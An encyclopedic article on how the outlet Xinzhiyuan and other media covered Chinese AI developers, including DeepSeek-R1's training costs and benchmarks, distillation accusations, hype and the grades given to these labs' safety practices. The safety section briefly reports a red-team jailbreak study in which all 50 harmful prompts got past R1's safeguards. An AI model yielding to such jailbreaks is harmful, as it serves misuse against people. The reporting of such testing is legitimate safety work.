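# Xinzhiyuan's reporting on Chinese AI developers

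## The outlet and its coverage of Chinese models up to 2024

Xinzhiyuan (新智元), or AI Era in English, is a Chinese-language outlet that reports on artificial intelligence. Yang Jing founded it in 2015, according to ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, which recommends Chinese sources to foreign readers and lists Xinzhiyuan first among its favourites "for headlines". The outlet publishes through an official account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Anyone can open such an account and send articles to subscribers' feeds, much as with an email newsletter. Government bodies, state and independent media, and companies all use them, so a reader can see a news report on a model alongside the developer's own announcement.

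Searches found no Xinzhiyuan articles from 2023 or 2024. Because the search was limited, this is not evidence about what the outlet published. It remains unclear how Xinzhiyuan covered Baidu's first chatbot, Zhipu's and Moonshot's models or the price war of May 2024. It is also unclear how it usually structures its articles, where its income comes from and whether it has ties to the companies it covers. Other sources document what the developers claimed in those years and the conditions under which Chinese media reported those claims.

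### The developers and the basic terms

Three of the six developers are large internet companies. Baidu runs China's leading search engine and makes the chatbot ERNIE Bot. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models, named after its chatbot Tongyi Qianwen. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao. In early 2026 Doubao had 340 million monthly users, compared with 170 million for Qwen's app and 130 million for DeepSeek's, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile in DoNews' *DeepSeek*, a page of news items.

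The others began as startups. By January 2024, the backers of Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, included Alibaba and Tencent. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the chatbot Kimi, introduced its founder, Yang Zhilin, to English-language readers through interviews such as China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*. Lily Yu, who interviewed DeepSeek's leader, Liang Wenfeng, considered the company the most discreet of China's seven large-model startups. In the interview, published in July 2024 on a sub-brand of the business news company 36Kr, Liang explained why DeepSeek favoured open source and how it had set off the price war among Chinese developers.

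In 2024, Zhipu released a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Zhipu AI's *GLM-4-9B-Chat* (2024), which describes the model, includes a table of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions used to compare models. In that table, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, scores 79.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while ChatGLM3-6B, an earlier Zhipu model, scores 72.3. On C-Eval, which consists of exam questions in Chinese, ChatGLM3-6B leads by 69.0 to 51.3. A headline announcing that a Chinese model has beaten an American one could therefore be true on one benchmark in such a table but not on another.

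Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. *A Brief Introduction to Synthetic Data for Large Language Model* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2024) found that most methods of producing artificial training data relied on distillation. It argued that distillation passes a stronger model's ability to a smaller one, which makes the ability cheaper to run but does little to extend what the most capable models can do. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. The most important example for Xinzhiyuan's later coverage is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025.

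### Claims to have matched OpenAI

Baidu presented ERNIE Bot in mid-March 2023 in a recorded demonstration. Alibaba followed on April 11, saying it would build Tongyi Qianwen into its smart speakers and office software while business customers tested it. *Beijing state media warns against 'excessive hype' around A.I* (Gordon, 2023) described companies hurrying to catch up after ChatGPT had apparently caught them off guard. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and the Chinese government had blocked its website. Few readers there could easily compare ChatGPT with a Chinese chatbot themselves, so they relied heavily on companies and journalists for comparisons.

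In October 2023, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, put ERNIE 4.0 through a series of questions in front of an audience in Beijing and said it matched GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. *百度发布最新版文心一言,自称与ChatGPT相比已经毫不逊色* (2023), a Bloomberg report published in Fortune China, attributes the comparison to Baidu in its headline, which translates roughly as "Baidu releases the latest ERNIE Bot, calling it in no way inferior to ChatGPT". It also reports that ERNIE Bot had 45 million users, compared with roughly 180 million for ChatGPT, and that Baidu's shares fell about 1.5 percent that day.

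Zhipu made much the same claim for GLM-4 in January 2024. The headline of TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Launches Domestic Large Model GLM-4 to Rival OpenAI* combines national and competitive language ("domestic" and "rival"), but the text attributes the comparison with GPT-4 to the company. Both reports show that an outlet could write a headline about a race with OpenAI and still tell its readers who claimed the result, though neither shows how Xinzhiyuan handled these launches.

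### Hype and its limits

Startling headlines about AI, and grand titles that scientists had not requested, were circulating on WeChat years before ChatGPT. After its release, state newspapers were among those complaining about hype. In April 2023, as Gordon reported, the *Economic Daily* pointed out that Chinese technology stocks had surged on predictions about AI although no commercial products were yet on sale, and it saw "signs of a valuation bubble". In mid-2024 a trade newspaper under the Central Propaganda Department told media organisations that AI-generated content was still in its infancy and that they should not blindly follow trends, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese journalism. Neither account names Xinzhiyuan, and both warnings concern general enthusiasm for AI rather than the headlines of specialist AI outlets.

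All Chinese media, including commercial outlets, work under Communist Party control. Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* describes a system that defines media as tools for building public trust in the Party and the state, and judges press controls under Xi Jinping to be the tightest since the late 1970s, with the possible exception of one three-year period. Media are also under pressure to cover technology positively. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI "a new focus of international competition", and in 2024 the country's internet regulator compared AI's potential for China to the Industrial Revolution's effect on Britain. According to the China Media Project, the authorities have made plain that the media's job is to spread positive messages about Chinese technology, which makes hype harder to challenge in public. Companies competing fiercely for attention add to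 the pressure for positive coverage.

Commercial outlets still had some room to express doubt, at least about products. State media celebrated the deals struck at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, but a reviewer for 36Kr, a privately owned outlet listed on Nasdaq, found nothing new there. The reviewer wrote that most of the big companies were doing the same thing with general-purpose models and generated pictures and videos. Official pressure alone would therefore not explain an uncritical article about a Chinese model.

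## Coverage of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025

In the last week of January 2025, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 won praise in Silicon Valley and then triggered a sell-off on Wall Street. Searches found no Xinzhiyuan articles from December 2024 to February 2025, so it is unknown whether the outlet covered R1 before it drew attention abroad, whether its coverage focused on the foreign reaction, and how accurately it reported the model's cost, scores and training. Other outlets' reports suggest which mistakes were easy to make, and DeepSeek's own papers contain the figures needed to check those reports.

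### The foreign reaction

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model with open weights, on December 26, 2024, and R1, which it built on V3, on January 20, 2025. Over the next weekend, DeepSeek's app replaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Wipes out Nearly $600 Billion in Market Value*. On Monday, January 27, shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, closed about 16.9 percent lower, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value, a record one-day fall for a US-listed company. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, attributed the fall to DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published V3's low training cost a month earlier, so investors were reacting late to it.

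Three outlets that cover Chinese business and technology focused on the foreign reaction to R1. TechNode (2025) opened its January 26 article with rising tensions in Silicon Valley. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, opened its article the next day with the attention R1 had drawn from Silicon Valley professionals, and TMTPost opened with Nvidia's shares. All three articles are in English and address readers abroad, so they are weak evidence of what Xinzhiyuan was telling its Chinese subscribers.

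Yicai relied mainly on foreign praise. It quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had written on X that "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones." LeCun wrote this to correct people who had concluded that China was overtaking the United States. Without that context, the sentence reads as praise for DeepSeek. TechNode and TMTPost preferred competitive framing, which presents a release mainly as a win or loss against a rival. They wrote that R1 "outperformed" American companies and that the app was "dethroning" ChatGPT. None of the three opened with nationalist framing, which would present R1 as an achievement of the Chinese nation or as a response to foreign pressure on China.

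TechNode's account also contains errors that a reader could have caught at the time. TechNode reported that V3 had outperformed Meta's Llama 4 on benchmarks, although Meta had not yet released Llama 4. It said R1 matched GPT-4, but DeepSeek had compared R1 with o1, OpenAI's newer and stronger reasoning model. It also presented the prices DeepSeek charged customers as R1's "training budget".

### What the $5.576 million paid for

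The best-known number of that week comes from V3's technical report, which later appeared in a bilingual edition as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2025). DeepSeek multiplied the hours its Nvidia H800 chips had run by $2, an assumed hourly rent per chip. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the R1 paper published in Nature that September, applies the same method to R1.

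| Training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: first training on a large body of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 in total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1: further training on top of V3 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so 2.788 million chip-hours amount to about 57 days. The cost figure is what DeepSeek would have paid to rent the chips for those days. It excludes the purchase of the chips, salaries, and the earlier research and trial runs that settled the model's design. The V3 report states that the figure excludes that research.

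Few of the accounts that repeated the figure got all of these details right. *Primers • DeepSeek V3*, a technical introduction, gives $5.576 million as the cost of the first stage of training alone, which actually cost $5.328 million. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that DeepSeek had created its model for less than $6 million. That is correct if it refers to the two training runs together, which cost $5.87 million, but not if it is read as the cost of developing R1. In September, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* made the opposite mistake, saying in its subheading that DeepSeek had made R1 for $300,000, which covers only the last step and requires a finished V3.

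Corrections to the $6 million claim circulated early. On January 27 the investor Gavin Baker, quoted in Fortune (2025), argued that the figure mattered less than the price of using R1, which Baker put at 93 percent below o1's. On February 7 the Japanese edition of 36Kr ran an article whose headline called the $6 million cost a misunderstanding and said DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips. NLI Research Institute (2025), a Japanese think tank, cited that article for the view that chips, hardware development and operations would bring DeepSeek's spending to billions of dollars, not far from that of American companies. 36Kr also carries Xinzhiyuan's work, but nothing links this article to Xinzhiyuan. Even without these corrections, a careful Chinese technology journalist could have distinguished the $6 million from DeepSeek's total spending, because the V3 report had already done so in December.

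### R1 and o1 on the benchmarks

The claim that R1 equalled o1 is based on a chart at the start of DeepSeek's January 2025 paper, *DeepSeek-R1*. The chart gives the following scores, which are percentages except for Codeforces, where the number is the share of human competitors the model outperformed.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
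| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 58.7 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |

R1 leads o1 on three of the six tests and trails on the other three. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* noted that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 in the company's fuller set of tests. It is therefore fair to say that R1 "equalled" o1, but not that it "beat" it.

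R1's leads are also very small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so R1's 0.6-point lead is less than a fifth of one problem, averaged over many attempts. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, its lead is fewer than two tasks. The widest gap in the chart is o1's lead of 4.2 points on GPQA Diamond, or about eight of its 198 questions.

Both columns also came from interested parties. DeepSeek tested R1 itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's published reports, because it had difficulty reaching o1 from mainland China. The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp handled the comparison much as Chinese outlets had handled the claims of Baidu and Zhipu. In a short report, *DeepSeek推論型のLLM「DeepSeek-R1」リリース* (2025), it stated in the headline that the two models perform equally and attributed the comparison to DeepSeek in the text.

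The chart's comparison between R1 and V3 drew less notice. R1's extra training doubled the score on AIME and raised the Codeforces result from the 59th percentile to the 96th, but it added only 2.3 points on MMLU. The training method explains why the gains were largest where a program can check whether an answer is right.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first made an experimental model called R1-Zero. It started from the basic version of V3, which had learned only to continue text, and applied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. The procedure ran in a loop:

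1. The model received a problem with a checkable answer, together with a template telling it to write out its reasoning before the answer.
2. It wrote a group of different attempts at the same problem.
3. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping to the template. No one graded the reasoning itself.
4. The training adjusted the model so that attempts scoring above the group's average became more likely and those below it less likely.

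In the fourth step, each attempt's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. Because this method compares attempts with one another, DeepSeek did not need the second large model that an older method uses to estimate how well an attempt should do.

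R1-Zero learned to write longer solutions, recheck its steps and try other approaches without being shown examples of how to do so. The version of the paper published in Nature reports that its AIME score rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

R1 itself therefore went through four stages. DeepSeek first tuned the basic V3 on a few thousand readable worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning as before, with an added reward for keeping to one language. In the third stage, it used the resulting model to generate many solutions, kept the correct ones, and added examples of tasks such as writing and factual questions. It then tuned the basic V3 again from the start on this combined set. The final stage was a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered general requests, with rewards that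 reflected human preferences.

Popular accounts easily confuse R1 with R1-Zero. R1-Zero learned to reason without any human examples, but R1's training included some. Even Nature Asia's press summary said R1 developed its reasoning steps through reinforcement learning "rather than human examples" (in translation). That emphasis is partly justified. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, only about two points above R1-Zero, so the worked examples improved its readability more than its mathematics. The summary also lists weaknesses that claims that R1 beat OpenAI tended to omit. R1 still mixed languages at times, worked best in Chinese and English, was sensitive to the wording of requests, and had not improved markedly on some software engineering tasks.

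### Reproduction and the accusation of distillation

Because DeepSeek had described its method, others could try it. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used R1-Zero's method to train a far smaller model on a single game, Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The game suits this kind of training because a program can check the result at once. The model learned to search for solutions and check them, which confirmed that the method worked at small scale. The Independent reported that the researchers had reproduced DeepSeek's chatbot for $30, but the experiment did not produce a copy of R1.

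On January 29, DW's *媒体：微软和OpenAI调查DeepSeek是否以不正当手段获取数据* (2025) relayed media reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data by improper means. DeepSeek was suspected of distilling OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid rivals to do. OpenAI said it was taking steps to protect its intellectual property. Baker had already said that DeepSeek probably could not have trained R1 without access to GPT-4o or o1, and that letting Chinese companies draw on American models seemed to defeat the purpose of US export restrictions.

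DeepSeek was open about using distillation. It had trained smaller models on R1's outputs, one of which beat OpenAI's o1-mini on four of the six benchmarks in the January chart, and R1's licence lets others train models on its outputs too. The dispute was over whether DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models without permission, and whether R1's reasoning ability came from them.

DeepSeek responded in September, in documents accompanying the Nature paper. Its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying examples generated by other language models, Scientific American reported. They conceded that V3's training text came from the web, where some pages contain answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from some of that material indirectly. This narrowed the disagreement but did not end it, because DeepSeek has not released the training data and outsiders cannot check its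 account. The Berkeley experiment gives that account some support. If a small model can learn to check its own work from rewards alone, R1 did not need o1's solutions to learn it, though this does not prove that DeepSeek trained R1 without OpenAI's outputs.

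## Coverage of Chinese developers and the US–China race since R1

Searches found no Xinzhiyuan articles on any of the six developers, or on American releases, between late January 2025, when Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max, and November 2026. This rules out the most direct test of whether the outlet is nationalist, which would compare how it described a Chinese model and an OpenAI, Google or Anthropic model in the same months. If it used the same superlatives for both, the tone would reflect the genre rather than national feeling.

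Other Chinese writers' articles on DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba show what a journalist covering the same releases could find out and publish. The searches found no comparable articles on Baidu or ByteDance, and Zhipu's models appear only in comparisons with other models.

### Zhu Songchun's criticism

In a speech on March 29, 2025, two months after R1, the prominent Chinese AI scientist Zhu Songchun complained about how the country's media covered AI. He was speaking at the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology gathering in Beijing. Zhu is dean of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research body tied to Peking University. Alex Colville described the speech for the China Media Project, drawing on a detailed summary by Tencent Technology, a news outlet owned by the internet company Tencent.

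Zhu argued that neither journalists nor the officials who promote AI understand much about how it works. He said journalists publish exaggerated stories, and the public believes them and presses officials for matching policies. He concluded that China's "limited understanding" was holding it back more than foreign restrictions on technology were. He thought developers were copying Silicon Valley by scaling up language models, and that a country that repeated the American path would always be a follower. He wanted more research into the nature of intelligence. He described six celebrated startups, including Zhipu, as risky, overvalued and so far unprofitable.

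The criticism concerned Chinese media and officials in general, and Colville's account does not mention Xinzhiyuan. The examples in the account are Colville's, not Zhu's, and come mainly from state media. Reporters from Xinhua, the state news agency, praised a model that Zhipu released at the forum, though none of them had tested it. An earlier Xinhua article praised the improved consistency of an image generator from the Chinese platform Vidu, but quoted only the company's chief executive and one user of X. When the China Media Project tried the generator, it found the results highly inconsistent. Readers can check any outlet's work for the same faults by looking at who tested the model and whom the journalist quoted.

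Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, took up Zhu's argument in the Taipei Times in June 2025. Her account of the speech relies on Colville's, so it is not independent confirmation, but she added an example of the harm hype can do. Medical researchers tied to Tsinghua University had warned that hospitals felt pressure from "social media discourse" to adopt DeepSeek to avoid looking backward. Doctors were also seeing patients who insisted on treatment plans written by DeepSeek. This supports Zhu's view that exaggeration affects decisions, although the researchers blamed social media rather than journalists.

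Thorbecke herself pointed out that American companies also exaggerate when promoting AI, so exaggeration need not come from Chinese nationalism. Zhu leads a research institute that could benefit if money moved from language models to basic research. There is also some doubt about what he said, because on April 15 a Peking University institute issued a "clarification" on his behalf, claiming that some outlets had misrepresented his remarks at a closed-door meeting. Colville took this as a possible sign of official displeasure. Xinhua and the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had left Zhu's warnings out of their coverage, but Tencent Technology, Caixin and The Paper had reported them. More commercially minded outlets could therefore publish an attack on AI hype, at least at first.

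### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released previews of two open-weight models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, in April 2026. The company claimed that V4-Pro was the best open model at coding and mathematics, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash*. But it said the model fell "marginally short" of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1-Pro, trailing them by about three to six months. A headline saying that V4 had overtaken the leading American models would have exceeded DeepSeek's own claims.

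Moonshot AI was similarly restrained when it introduced Kimi K3 on July 16. In *Kimi K3*, the company calls the 2.8-trillion-parameter model the first open model of its size. It concedes that K3 performs worse overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but claims that K3 consistently beat the other models Moonshot tested. Within a week, two Chinese commentators had used the release in quite different ways.

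Xu (2026), in *最像DeepSeek的Kimi K3，没有复制关键一击*, argued that K3 resembled DeepSeek's breakthrough but lacked its decisive advantage, low cost. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had found that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task in its evaluations, more than 20 times V4-Pro's cost of about $0.04. Xu reported that K3 had entered the firm's overall index in third place and slipped to fourth by July 21. K3 also led a ranking of web-page programming on Arena, where users vote on models' work, but Xu noted that this ranking reflects how pages look and behave and what users prefer, and does not cover all programming ability. Xu also reported that Moonshot had not yet published K3's licence or full technical report, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing power.

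A day later She Zongming wrote a more celebratory column for DoNews, *取次硅谷懒回顾，半缘DeepSeek半缘Kimi*. The title adapts a Tang dynasty love poem to say that DeepSeek and Kimi have left the writer with little desire to look back at Silicon Valley. The column mocks AI coverage that promises a shock every three days and an explosion every five, and ranks praise from rivals above praise from Chinese peers, with a company's own publicity last. Much of its evidence is therefore foreign, including Elon Musk's one-word verdict, "Impressive", a Wall Street Journal headline, "The Kimi Shock", and a fall of about $470 billion in the value of American AI shares. Yicai's coverage of R1 had relied on foreign praise in much the same way.

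Foreign alarm shows that people took K3 seriously, but it is poor evidence of what the model can do. The DoNews column treats first place in Arena's web-page ranking as first place among the world's programming models, without Xu's explanation. It also says K3 had overtaken foreign flagship models in understanding long texts, writing complex code and combining text with images, but gives no scores. Yet it explicitly rejects a triumphal story of a rising East and declining West, and lists China's remaining weaknesses as advanced chips, a less mature commercial ecosystem, much lower revenue at its AI startups and a shortage of top researchers.

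These releases are relevant to Zhu's forecast as well as his complaint about the media. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor quoted in the column, said open models used to be six to nine months behind the best models and might now be only two or three months behind. Chinese developers had narrowed the gap considerably with the approach Zhu doubted, though they said they were still behind. The column also quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, a developer the Chinese press celebrates. He saw the real gap with the United States as one between originality and imitation, which is close to Zhu's own view.

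### Qwen3.8-Max and the choice of rivals

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max on July 19, saying it might be the most powerful model apart from Fable 5, and formally released it on August 3. The next day, Lei Jing examined that claim in *千问迎战Kimi、DeepSeek，阿里的胜算在哪？*, a TMTPost article on Alibaba's chances against Kimi and DeepSeek. The article gives the following results, the first three published by Alibaba and the rest from Arena's user votes.

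| Test | Qwen3.8-Max | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 93 | 64.8 for the previous Qwen model |
| Agents' Last Exam (tasks completed) | 27% | 11.8% for the previous Qwen model |
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to real software) | 67.7 | 80.0 for Fable 5; 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Arena, images | 2nd | 13 points behind the leader |
| Arena, text | 5th | 13 points behind the leader |
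| Arena, web pages | 4th | 37 points behind the leader |

Qwen had improved greatly on its predecessor, but these results do not show that it was second only to Fable 5, since it also trailed Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, on SWE-bench Pro. One of the developers Lei interviewed found clear progress in programming but called the model "a bit lazy", because it left a website's drag function unfinished and displayed raw code on the page. Alibaba's most impressive demonstration was a software project that Qwen built over about 16 days. Lei noted that Alibaba had set up the project, and that outside developers had yet to show whether the model could work as reliably on other tasks.

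Lei also noticed that Alibaba had compared its previous model with those of Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek, but compared the new one only with flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When Lei added K3, Qwen led on just one of the benchmarks for which both companies had published results, a test of office-style workflows, and trailed on most of the others. A developer quoted in the article also judged Qwen weaker at coding than K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2. An article that used Alibaba's own comparisons and presented the release only as a contest with the United States would have left out that another Chinese model was ahead.

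Lei's comparison with DeepSeek is less reliable because it uses the smaller V4-Flash instead of V4-Pro. DeepSeek had released a preview of V4-Pro in April, and Xu had cited a test of it two weeks before Lei's article. Lei nevertheless justified using Flash by saying that Pro had not been released and that only Flash had published scores. Qwen's lead in the comparison is therefore over the weaker of DeepSeek's two models.

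Criticism of Chinese developers extended to how they treated customers. In November TMTPost published Hua Wei's *Kimi 半年三次道歉* ("Kimi apologizes three times in half a year"), whose headline also includes the question of whether stronger models make for a harder business. The complaint was that the service used up subscribers' allowances too quickly. The article opens with OpenAI, which had just adjusted its own limits after similar complaints, and so presents the Chinese and American companies as facing the same problem.

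### National achievement and the charge of nationalism

Gu Yekai's article in the party newspaper People's Daily, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), is a clear example of nationalist framing. Its headline says that domestic models are leading the world's open-source ecosystem and have passed 10 billion downloads, a total Gu took from China's industry ministry. The article adds that Chinese models had ranked first for 29 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a service through which customers use models from many companies. In the week of November 9 to 15, they processed 119.1 trillion tokens (the small pieces into which models divide text) there.

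Both figures measure popularity, which depends on price and availability as well as quality. Gu mentioned that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro had been released and called it the largest open model in the world, but did not compare it with the closed American models. Gu quoted officials, researchers, executives and users, none of whom was critical. Xu and Lei, by contrast, wrote about particular companies and their products, and both reported where those products fell short.

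Foreign journalists can frame a Chinese release in similar terms. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* described K3 as an apparent triumph for China in the face of American export controls. The same description would count as nationalist framing in a Chinese outlet, so words like "shock" and "triumph" are weak evidence of a writer's loyalties on their own. To judge Xinzhiyuan, a reader would need to compare its articles on K3 with those on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the American models that Moonshot acknowledged were ahead, and check whether it reported K3's losses as prominently as its wins. The joke about constant shocks in the DoNews column suggests that superlatives are common in the genre, but it does not name any outlet or distinguish Chinese releases from American ones.

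### Export controls and distillation

American export controls restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Zhu considered such restrictions a lesser problem than China's own misunderstanding of AI. The DoNews columnist took the chip shortage more seriously and warned readers not to be misled by a joke that Nvidia is a small version of Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. Gu did not mention the controls, but reported that the delivery company Meituan had released a trillion-parameter model in June, trained and run entirely on domestic computing power. This is evidence that training on that scale is possible without American chips, though it does not show that Chinese chips are as good or as plentiful. Gu's source for the technical progress was the head of Meituan's own model team.

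The dispute over distillation resumed on February 23, 2026, when Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale campaigns to take training data from American companies, according to Trivium China's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI firms of model distillation* (2026). Anthropic accused Moonshot of using 3.4 million fraudulent exchanges with Claude to train its own models. That accusation drew limited attention at first but spread widely after K3's release, according to TMTPost's *指控蒸馏的这一周，美国公司在 Kimi 上炼丹*.

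According to the headline of that July commentary, American companies were building their own models on Kimi the same week that the distillation charge was made. The contrast is effective as a retort, but it does not answer Anthropic's accusation, because building on weights that Moonshot chose to publish is different from taking Claude's outputs against Anthropic's wishes.

The two Chinese commentaries also describe the American response differently. The TMTPost commentary reports that Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI, urged the US government to have agencies warn of possible back doors in Chinese models, even without evidence. The DoNews column reports only that Ball predicted protectionist regulation. They may be describing different posts, but only the TMTPost commentary gives the impression that Ball wanted the restrictions rather than merely expected them.

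K3's release set off an outpouring of national pride on Chinese social media. Morningstar quoted a blogger on the Chinese platform QQ who called the model a "source of our glory" and argued that distillation could not produce such quality. But K3's quality cannot show whether Moonshot used distillation, because a developer can combine distillation with its own research, and K3 still trailed one of Anthropic's models. Checking the accusation would require Anthropic's records of the exchanges and Moonshot's training data.

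## Attention to the safety practices of Chinese developers

A developer's safety practices are what it does to find and reduce harm from its models, such as testing them before release, publishing the results and making public commitments. Brief searches, which could have missed some coverage, found no Xinzhiyuan article on Zhipu's commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first outside tests of R1, the US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, an American institute's safety grades or DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026. The only Xinzhiyuan article on AI risk found in these searches, from April 2025, is about an American forecast.

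### Commitments made in 2024

In May 2024, Zhipu and 15 other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an online summit hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. The signatories, who included Amazon, Google and OpenAI, promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the text as a private-sector proposal that no authority has enacted.

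Reporters could easily present the signing as a Chinese startup taking its place beside OpenAI. They could also check later what Zhipu did about its framework. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), reviewers gave the company, by then called Z.ai, a D- for safety frameworks, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+.

DeepSeek and other Chinese companies made their own safety commitments in December 2024. Singer (2025) drew attention to them in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* on January 28, the day after Nvidia's record fall, so the information was available when interest in DeepSeek was at its height. The searches did not cover these commitments, so it is unknown how Xinzhiyuan treated them.

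### Tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025

Within two weeks of R1's release, researchers from the network company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to jailbreak it, that is, to get it to answer harmful requests despite its safety training. They succeeded with all 50 of their prompts (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*). According to Futurism, the success rate against Meta's Llama 3.1, another model with open weights, was 96 percent, a difference of only two prompts. The test is therefore good evidence that R1 was easy to misuse, but it gives little reason to think that Chinese models were worse than American ones.

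A Chinese journalist could also get such findings from sources other than an American company. Researchers tested DeepSeek's models in Chinese and English, using questions they wrote to suit Chinese society, and found serious weaknesses in areas such as discrimination and sexual content.

In September 2025 DeepSeek itself published safety results alongside the Nature version of the R1 paper. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called it the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models. The main finding was that open models are particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks. A reporter could easily have missed the safety results. Nature Asia's press summary covers R1's training, scores and technical weaknesses but omits the safety tests, and Scientific American led with R1's cost and the distillation dispute.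 It is unclear how much attention Xinzhiyuan gave the safety material.

The US government published its own evaluation the same month. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It warned that the models' security flaws and censorship could put developers, consumers and US national security at risk. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI dominates. A Chinese reporter had good reason to question an evaluation described this way, but Lutnick's language does not make the security findings wrong.

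The center evaluated DeepSeek again in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek had estimated three to six months. The evaluation gave journalists a second estimate to compare with the company's, though it came from a government with its own stake in the AI race.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asks a panel of academics and governance experts to grade leading AI companies. The grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The table gives the results from the July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions. It includes Anthropic, which came first each time, for comparison.

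| Edition | Zhipu (Z.ai) | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | F (0.62) | F (0.37) | not graded | C+ (2.64) |
| December 2025 | D (1.12) | D (1.02) | D- (0.98) | C+ (2.67) |
| July 2026 | D- (0.88) | F (0.47) | D- (0.87) | C+ (2.66) |

The institute did not grade Moonshot, Baidu or ByteDance in any of the three editions. It also changed its indicators between editions, so a small difference in a company's score may not reflect a change in what the company did.

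The grades depend partly on what companies disclose, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little would get a low grade. Fortune (2025) reported that the December reviewers worked from public material and from survey answers from only five of the eight companies.

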